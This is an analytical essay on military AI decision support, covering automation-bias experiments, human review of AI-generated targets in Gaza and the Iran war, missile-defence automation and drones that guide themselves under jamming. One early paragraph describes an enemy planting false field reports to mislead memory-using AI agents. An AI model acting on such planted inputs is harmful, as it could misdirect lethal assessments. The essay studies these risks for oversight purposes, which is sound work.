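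The claim about machines' ability is the least secure part of Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because better models keep weakening it. Better models won't make judgments about civilian deaths or war aims much easier to verify, and it is up to governments and citizens whether to grant machines authority.

### How an enemy makes judgment harder

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that an enemy facing an army with good AI will try to make that army's judgments harder. Suppose destroying a launcher is worth 10 to the army and the expected harm to civilians counts as 2, so the strike is worthwhile. The enemy then parks the launcher in the courtyard of a clinic, and the expected harm rises to 12. The software still recognises the launcher, but better recognition wouldn't help, because hitting the launcher itself would now cause the harm. If some officers put the harm at 12 and others at 7, they will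 disagree about whether to strike.

A fixed rule can make this tactic easier to use. If the enemy learns that the software never proposes a strike with more than five expected civilian deaths, the enemy knows roughly how many people to keep near each launcher. The army could keep the number secret, or leave the decision to officers whose answers are harder to predict. But either choice would make it harder for the army's own lawyers and allies to tell whether it was treating similar cases alike.

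Disinformation can influence the people who set limits on military action. After a strike, the enemy might circulate a false report that the building was a shelter. Commanders have to decide whether to pause similar strikes without yet knowing the truth, and an ally may withdraw permission to use its airfields in the meantime. Commanders can't solve this by dismissing every such report, because some will be true and the army would miss its own mistakes.

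The enemy can also plant messages to mislead agents that read intercepted messages and field reports. Davidovic describes agents that remember past observations and use them to interpret new ones. A planted report that an area is safe, or that a convoy is carrying weapons, could therefore affect assessments long after it arrived.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect AI to spread judgment among more people, from junior soldiers to civilian officials. Each of these people may be able to delay or block a decision, which gives the enemy more disagreements to exploit. In their 2020 paper, Goldfarb and Lindsay predict indecision and political bargaining over operations, but they base this forecast on incentives and don't test it against actual wars. An army could avoid some of the bargaining by putting the judgment into one central rule, but the enemy would then need to discover only that rule.

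## What a human check adds

Armies usually respond to doubts about a machine's judgment by requiring a person to approve its recommendations. This helps only if the person stops the wrong recommendations and lets the right ones through. Suppose a targeting system recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are sound and 10 are mistakes. An officer who approves all of them only adds delay. An officer who distrusts the system and refuses every fifth recommendation, regardless of merit, will on average block 18 sound strikes and 2 mistakes. Of the 80 strikes that go ahead, 8 are mistakes, so the error rate is still 10 per cent. An officer who refuses 8 of the mistakes and 9 of the sound strikes approves 83, of which only 2 are mistakes.

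Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is giving a machine's output less weight than equally good human advice. *What is Human in Judgment* cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

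An officer who gives little weight to a system that is often wrong is being sensible. To tell whether people trust a machine too little or too much, researchers therefore need to know the right answer, or at least how reliable the machine is. Some of the military experiments measure only how willing people are to go along with the machine.

### Approving a strike

Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky of the University of Haifa tested whether people defer to a machine when lives are at stake. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision support system. The difference was clearest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving participants more detailed information removed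 the difference, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This appears to be *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published in July. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces its abstract, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, explanations reduced the aversion, a slightly more cautious claim than Shereshevsky's. Neither summary gives the size of the gap.

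This is strong evidence against the assumption that military personnel will approve whatever a machine suggests, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The officer who refused every fifth strike would also look averse in such an experiment. The lower approval rate may even be justified, since someone who doesn't know how often a system is wrong has good reason to hesitate before a strike that could kill many civilians.

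The effect of extra detail is also hard to interpret. Detail helps if it lets an officer see why a recommendation is right or wrong. But if a system has picked the wrong building because of an old database entry, it can display that entry as the reason for the choice, and the officer may become more confident in the wrong target.

A smaller Australian experiment used scenarios that did have right answers. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away and watched 12 video clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger with a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The trainee could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition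 software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Read as an ordinary logistic model, the estimates for the sharper version of one scene imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera. A correct label could have prevented many of these mistaken shootings. However, the researchers had warned everyone that labels might be wrong, and with only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

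In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. Because the systems were hypothetical, the survey doesn't show what the officers would do with a real recommendation.

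### Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, the United States and several US allies. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its partly hidden wings and tail. In most rounds, the person then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

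People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people with a little knowledge. People followed human advice more often than AI advice when both sources were well tested, but followed AI advice more often when both were still in testing.

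Participants who changed their answers were relying on the advice, which is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. They had identified just over half of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to stick with their own answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on a machine than of whether that reliance is excessive.

*What is Human in Judgment* reports a May 2025 study in which Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. About half of these trials had correct advice, so this mistake was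 impossible in them. In the trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and sex.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was well tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), and whether the source was a human or an AI made little difference. An army would want its reviewers to respond to evidence of reliability in this way. But military training may not have produced this result, because the cadets had volunteered and took part three years after the public did, by which time many more people had seen AI make mistakes. In the statistical model, neither the cadets' greater knowledge of AI nor their better scores in practice explained the difference between them and the public.

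The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so it would mean that people rejected nearly nine-tenths of that advice. The number of trials suggests that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

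### When the pair does worse than its better half

A reviewer working with a machine may do better than they would unaided but still worse than the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

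| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human with AI, against the human alone | +0.64 |
| Human with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the human alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than the human | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an officer approving a strike does. The losses were in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (effect size −0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

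Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. In one set of experiments, the AI was right about 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying photographs of birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and people with the AI scored 69 per cent, four points lower than the AI alone. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI scored 90 per cent. If human and machine errors were independent, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored about 88 per cent on the reviews, 19 points more than people with the AI achieved, and about 95 per cent on the birds, 5 points more.

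Human reviewers tended to make the results worse when the machine was already better than people, which is a problem for any policy that adds a reviewer at that point. This finding is an average and doesn't apply to every task. The results varied enormously, and most of the experiments were civilian and predate today's models. A reviewer could be worth having even if overall accuracy fell, provided they prevented the most serious mistakes. In the air-defence example, shooting down a friendly aircraft was ten times as bad as missing an attacker, so an officer who prevented one such shot could let nine attackers through and still reduce the total loss.

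Dividing the work between people and machines may do better than having both make the whole decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. The average result of those three was positive (+0.22), but there were too few to rule out chance.

### Patriot, Aegis and the default

Experiments give every participant the chance to say no, but weapon crews may not have that chance, even when the rules provide for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two incidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. That practice made it harder for crews to correct the system's initial errors.

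A default determines what happens when the operator hasn't decided in time, so whoever sets it decides those cases in advance. Suppose a battery faces 100 tracks and its operators have time to form their own view of only 70. Of the other 30, 25 are attackers and 5 are friendly. If the system fires unless someone stops it, it shoots at all 5 friendly aircraft. If it holds fire unless someone approves, all 25 attackers get through. The earlier air-defence example assigned a loss of 100 to a wrong engagement and 10 to a missed attacker. With those values, firing by default loses 500 and holding fire loses 250. Firing would be the better default if the loss from a missed attacker were above 20, as it might be if the attackers were missiles aimed at a crowded base.

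Training affects how often an operator catches the system's errors. An operator who has practised with false tracks may recognise one in seconds. An operator who has learned mainly to carry out the system's recommendations may not look for one. That operator will have no basis for doubting the display, and so no reason to press the button that stops the engagement.

Kahn and colleagues describe the US Army's management of Patriot as "a bias towards the system" and the US Navy's management of Aegis as "a bias towards the human". They trace the difference to doctrine, training and procedures. The Vincennes shows that the Navy's approach is also dangerous, because a crew that feels free to overrule the machine can do so when the machine is right, especially under stress. Telling operators to be more sceptical would lead them to accept fewer of the system's errors but reject more of its correct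 outputs, unless they also learned when the system tends to fail.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what participants could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could look directly at the stranger's hands, and they ignored the labels. People with weaker evidence of their own are easier to influence. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices mirrored the recommendations' racial biases, even when those biases were moderate. A résumé rarely shows who would be best at a job, so the recommendations could influence the choice more.

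Higher stakes seem to have the opposite effect, since the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to rely on the machine when many civilians might die. An officer approving strikes in a real war faces very high stakes and often can see the target only through the system that recommended it. None of these experiments fully combines these two conditions.

| Experiment | What resembles war | What doesn't |
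|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel, a replica of real software, civilian lives at stake | No real deaths |
| Dobos and colleagues | Trainee officers, moving images, a decision to shoot | A direct view of the person, and a warning that labels could be wrong |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Seconds to decide, partly hidden aircraft | Civilian participants, advice wrong about half the time |
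| *What is Human in Judgment* | The same task with future officers | Advice wrong about half the time |

The aircraft experiments probably understate automation bias, for two reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer at a targeting screen usually sees the recommendation first. The experimental system was also wrong half the time, and no army would field a system like that. *What is Human in Judgment* cites an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In an example from Kahn and colleagues, Tesla's president tested Autopilot a few weeks before the first fatal American crash involving it, in 2016, and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

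A more accurate machine can be safer even if its reviewer is less attentive. If a system is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, 5 get through. If a better system is wrong in 2 of 100 and the reviewer, now bored, catches one mistake in ten, an average of 1.8 get through. The improvement comes entirely from the machine, so the army could not count on the reviewer if an enemy found a way to fool the system.

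### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs some evidence that did not come through the machine, such as data from a different sensor, a report from someone near the target or the judgment of an analyst who hasn't seen the recommendation. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and machines made systematically different errors. An army can preserve some of that difference by having officers record their own assessment before seeing the system's recommendation, as participants in the aircraft experiments did.

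Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, neither the AI's explanations nor its confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This is compatible with the Israeli finding, since an explanation can make people more willing to approve a recommendation without making them better at judging it.

Independent evidence is useful only if there is time to consult it. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Officers in Gaza reportedly approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds. Suppose an officer has an hour for 60 recommendations, of which 6 are wrong. If the officer looks at each for one minute and catches a tenth of the mistakes, they will find 0.6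 on average. If a proper check takes four minutes and catches 80 per cent, the officer can check 15 recommendations chosen at random and find 1.2 on average. Checking the 15 most doubtful ones instead should find more. But the other 45 go ahead unchecked unless the army is willing to let them wait.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, even when the machine is right. The law of war permits attacks on lawful military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often left such targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lacked the means to attack them all. Shereshevsky, drawing on work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, worries that AI will erode this restraint. In their illustration, a human-led process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. An officer whose only job is to confirm that each target is genuine and lawful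 would have no grounds for rejecting any of them, even if the total destruction served no purpose. A tired officer will also tend to approve targets if every refusal requires a written justification and approval takes only a click.

Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. In the aircraft experiments, participants learned the right answer immediately after each practice round. An officer may never learn whether the system correctly identified a building that a strike destroyed, and learns even less about a strike that never happened. Commanders can keep some refused targets under observation and tell the person who refused them what they find. They can also plant known mistakes among the recommendations during exercises. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their true detection rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 66 and 90 per cent. If they catch only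 5, the army should require the same accuracy from the system as it would if nobody were checking.

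## How speed, volume and jamming move decisions

Reviewers need enough time for each case, and a drone pilot also needs a working radio link to the weapon. In war, time can run short and the link can fail. An army may then leave more decisions to machines even though its data have not improved and its judgments are no easier to write down.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known example of a target list too long for people to check is from Gaza, although most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets during the war. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

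According to the officers, the Israeli army had previously bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior. For each target, an officer had to confirm the person's rank, find the house and establish when the person was home. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the policy to every member of Hamas's military wing. There were tens of thousands of them, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones before the war, so officers could no longer check each target by hand.

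The army turned to Lavender, software trained on data about known militants. It scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled those militants, for instance in their patterns of communication. Officers set a cut-off, and anyone above it was listed as a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

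One officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to check that the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said. According to B., the most common mistake was targeting a son, brother or other man who now had a militant's phone, which this check could not catch. Another program then alerted officers when the target came home.

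An error rate of 10 per cent on 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The true number could be higher, because B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked people with lower scores. Suppose 20,000 people were above the original cut-off and 90 per cent of them were militants, while only 60 per cent of the next 17,000 were. The full list would then contain 8,800 mistakes, or 24 per cent. Checking several hundred names at one cut-off therefore gives little information about the error rate at another. The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants.

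Some of the officers defended the method. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, and accepted that civilians would die as a result. In the terms of the air-defence rule, this officer gave a lot of weight to the time spent on review and little to the harm of killing the wrong person, and neither weight depends on the length of the list.

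The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In its reply, published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

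Part of the disagreement may be about rules and practice, since an army can require an independent check that its officers skip. The denial about prediction is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli intelligence commander. Abraham, citing a recording, reports that the commander described software for finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, with officers setting the threshold for attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. The 20-second figure needs care because it describes one officer's own routine in the original investigation, but +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributes it to officers in general.

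The Gospel, which Israel acknowledges using, recommends buildings, equipment and other military targets to an analyst. *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023) cites the legal scholar Tal Mimran, who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting. He estimates that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and thinks the Gospel and related systems can suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. A former Israeli chief of staff, quoted by Tech Brew, gave a figure of about 100 a day for one system, compared with 50 a year before. The two daily rates differ by a factor of about five, but both are far higher than the earlier rates.

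After the 2021 conflict in Gaza, a review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that the Israeli military had kept plenty of examples of targets to train the Gospel, but not the ones its analysts had rejected. Without those examples, analysts would have had to catch more of the system's mistakes themselves. Mimran instead expects that analysts under pressure will find it easier to accept its advice. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments were reluctant to rely on a machine, but B. says commanders shouted for more targets, and an experiment can't easily reproduce that pressure.

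Volume can also move decisions to lower ranks. One of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said.

### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States has published more about the pace of its Iran campaign than about how its officers checked the targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, including more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,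 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to achieve this pace. The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

According to CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When the user selects one, Maven compares nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then chooses an option, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to copy information between eight or nine separate systems to do this.

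Accounts differ on what Claude added to Maven. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, adds that the system recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helped coordinate Maven's other models, many of which predate language models, and argues that Claude did not recommend targets directly.

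These accounts are compatible if the reporters were describing the whole system's output and Defense One was describing one component. The difference matters when tracing a mistake, because a wrong coordinate probably came from a database or a vision model, while an odd ranking might have come from the language model.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, stated the official position in March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop reports that he also said AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* both conclude that the public can't tell how much oversight people exercised. Cooper's statement that humans decide would be true whether they took 20 seconds or two hours to approve a strike.

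The rate of strikes also doesn't show how fast people approved them. Defense One describes intelligence staff building a database of thousands of possible targets, and much of that work can happen before a war begins. American officers may have had weeks to examine a bunker they bombed in the first hour. But an early check goes out of date, as it did with the school in Minab, so someone has to check the target again shortly before the strike.

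Faster software could in principle leave more time for such checks. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. In a 12-hour shift, that leaves about 22 minutes for analysis, and halving the collection time would add almost six hours. An army can use those hours to examine each target more carefully or to produce more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible.

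### How many reviewers a thousand targets need

One person can check 1,000 targets in less than six hours if each check takes 20 seconds. If each takes two hours, the job requires 2,000 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for about 167 people.

| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 14 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 42 |
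| 2 hours | 2,000 | 167 |

Two hours is only an assumption, since some targets need five minutes and others need days. The first day was also unusually demanding. American forces struck an average of about 342 targets a day over the whole 38 days, and 57 people could have given each target two hours. On the first day, the same 57 people could have given each of the 1,000 targets only about 41 minutes. An army that staffs its review for an average day will therefore rush its checks on the day with the most strikes, unless it does much of the checking beforehand.

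A team of 167 would be small compared with the number of staff Maven is supposed to save. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000 staff. Tech Brew applies the comparison to the Iran war, but the evidence comes from the exercises. If the saving is roughly right, the army could add 167 people to check targets and still need less than a tenth of the old staff.

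The same calculation is less reassuring for Gaza, where two hours for each of 37,000 people comes to 74,000 hours, or about two months' work for 100 analysts. The old procedure for a single senior militant probably took much longer than two hours. One of Abraham's sources said there was no time in war to investigate every target, which is true if the army insists on attacking all of them at once. But it could have attacked fewer people, or started with those it had already investigated.

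Adding reviewers doesn't automatically improve the review. Reviewers must be able to interpret imagery and intercepted messages, and many people with those skills may already have other jobs. If all 167 reviewers rely on the same outdated database, they will repeat its mistakes. But these are problems of recruitment, training and access to evidence. The number of targets makes 20-second approvals unavoidable only if commanders have already fixed both the pace of attacks and the number of reviewers.

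### Why armies automated missile defence early

An incoming missile sets a deadline that commanders can't change. Suppose a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. The crew wants to destroy it at least 5 kilometres from the ship. The radar needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the interceptor needs 6 seconds to travel those 5 kilometres.

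At 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile takes 77 seconds to come within 5 kilometres, which gives the crew about a minute to decide. At 900 metres a second it takes 26 seconds, and the crew have 10 seconds to decide. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, one operator has two and a half seconds for each. Waiting for human review would then let missiles through, so no case would be worth sending to a person.

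Navies and air-defence forces therefore automated defence against incoming missiles long before modern machine learning. The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at an approaching missile by itself once the crew have switched it to automatic. Iron Dome and Patriot have similar modes. The job also suits a machine better than most because missiles are easier to tell apart from harmless objects, few of which fly straight at a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound. The goal is clear, and the target usually has nobody aboard.

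People still decide, but they do so earlier, by choosing when to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it covers and which kinds of track it may engage. Choices that suit an empty ocean can be bad an hour later, when friendly aircraft are returning through the same airspace. Speed therefore makes the crew's knowledge of who else is in the area more important, even though they have no time to apply it to each missile.

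The attacker in an air campaign usually has more time to decide. An ammunition factory will still be there tomorrow, so a commander who spends another two hours reviewing its file loses little unless the enemy is about to move the ammunition. Waiting is riskier with a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away or fire. Much of the case for speed in Iran also concerns the campaign as a whole. Cooper wanted American leaders to decide faster than the enemy could react, and Klare reports that US officials valued quick, continuous strikes because they stopped Iran from rebuilding.

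Some benefits of speed don't depend on approving attacks faster. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircraft in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the old warnings could have reached a crew long after they had passed the danger. If a warning was false, the crew would usually only have to take a detour.

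The benefit of a faster bombing campaign is harder to show. Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. O'Connor reports that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for victory. A slower campaign might have done no better, but there is little evidence so far that officers had to hurry their checks to win.

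### Drones that lose their radio link

Jamming can stop a drone pilot from carrying out a decision already made. The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio. The Russians and Ukrainians protect vehicles and trenches with jammers, which drown the steering signal in radio noise.

Jamming becomes more effective as the drone approaches a jammer near its target. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the target and the jammer is beside the target, the drone is equally far from both at the halfway point. At 500 metres from the target, it is 9.5 kilometres from the pilot, 19 times its distance from the jammer, so the jammer's signal is 361 times stronger relative to the pilot's than it was halfway. Hills and buildings may also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore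 most likely to lose control in the last few seconds, when aim matters most.

In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying these drones hit their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots' hit rates could be as low as 10 per cent. The official expected AI to raise the hit rate to about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. On average, a unit needs 2.5 drones per hit at a 40 per cent hit rate and would need 1.25 at 80 per cent. Camouflage makes that forecast optimistic unless the pilot has already picked the target.

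Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes the handover as seen in the drone's own video. The link fails several times early in the recording. At 56 seconds, the display shows that the drone is waiting for someone to confirm the target, and six seconds later it has locked on. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex describes a strike from 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and says his unit could not have hit it without such guidance.

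The pilot still decides which object to attack but no longer steers the drone and, if the link is dead, cannot call off the attack. This matters more the farther the drone has to fly. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* puts the machine-guided stretch at several hundred metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a person on foot might walk 25 metres. From 2 kilometres away, the longest lock that Ukrainian developers report, the flight takes 72 seconds and the same person could walk 100 metres. A truck that was alone on the road when the pilot selected it may therefore have people near it when the drone arrives.

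A pilot who loses the link to a drone can no longer turn it back, and a drone without guidance may then fly on blindly and explode wherever it lands. In that case, software that keeps the drone on the chosen truck probably makes the attack safer for people nearby as well as more effective.

Both Russia and Ukraine have adopted this division of work. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia began mass production in 2025 of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in by itself on a target its operator has chosen. Trench Art reports that Ukraine began using machine guidance on a large scale in short-range drones in 2025 and in medium-range drones in 2026.

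Drones rely more on software during longer flights. Jammers can also block or falsify satellite navigation, so Ukraine's long-range drones find their way by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Euromaidan Press reports that on the final approach the drone switches from manual to autonomous control and analyses live video to identify military equipment. An operator who sends a drone to a particular fuel tank makes nearly the same decision as the pilot who picked the truck, but one who sends it to an airfield and lets the software choose among the aircraft also delegates part of the target selection. Even so, CSIS finds that Ukrainian systems typically automate particular functions rather than find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves.

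### Lawful strikes without restraint

Much of the debate about these systems concerns mistakes, such as software marking a civilian as a fighter. The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky observe in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* that discussion of autonomous weapons has concentrated on whether they can comply with the law of war. A machine that complied perfectly could still attack everything the law allows, which armies have rarely done.

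They argue that armies have held back partly because they could not find or strike every lawful target, and that AI decision support weakens this limit. At the 50 targets a day in Shereshevsky's illustration, an army would have more than 18,000 in a year, compared with 100 from the old human-led process.

Total civilian harm can become enormous even if every strike is lawful. Suppose each strike is expected to kill two civilians, and a competent lawyer finds every time that the military advantage justifies this. A hundred strikes would kill 200 civilians, and 18,000 strikes would kill 36,000. The proportionality rule requires comparing harm and advantage for each attack separately, so no one has to consider whether the combined toll is acceptable. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical reasons for restraint are weakest there.

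A strict reading of proportionality would slow this down. Destroying the first rocket launcher may save a town, but destroying the five-hundredth may save very little if the enemy has almost no rockets left. Civilian deaths that were acceptable in the first strike would be excessive in the later one. Civilians lose this protection if the army fixes the acceptable number of deaths in advance. Abraham's sources say the Israeli military did this in Gaza, and that for much of the time it allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for any junior militant. The military denies making such assessments by category.

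Shereshevsky and Shany propose tightening the rule for strikes that AI helps to select. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a fixed number could encourage a defender to put more soldiers among civilians. An army could also avoid the stricter rule by denying that AI selected the target, and outsiders could seldom prove otherwise.

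Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical, and the evidence from Gaza is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. Israel reported striking about 1,500 targets in its 2021 conflict there, roughly 200 of them generated by the Gospel. It reported striking more than 22,000 in a little over two months from October 2023, and Brumfiel calculates that the daily rate more than doubled. But the government had a far more ambitious war aim after 7 October, and nobody outside the military knows how many of the 22,000 targets came from AI. Shereshevsky leaves open whether Israel would have caused much less destruction without these systems.

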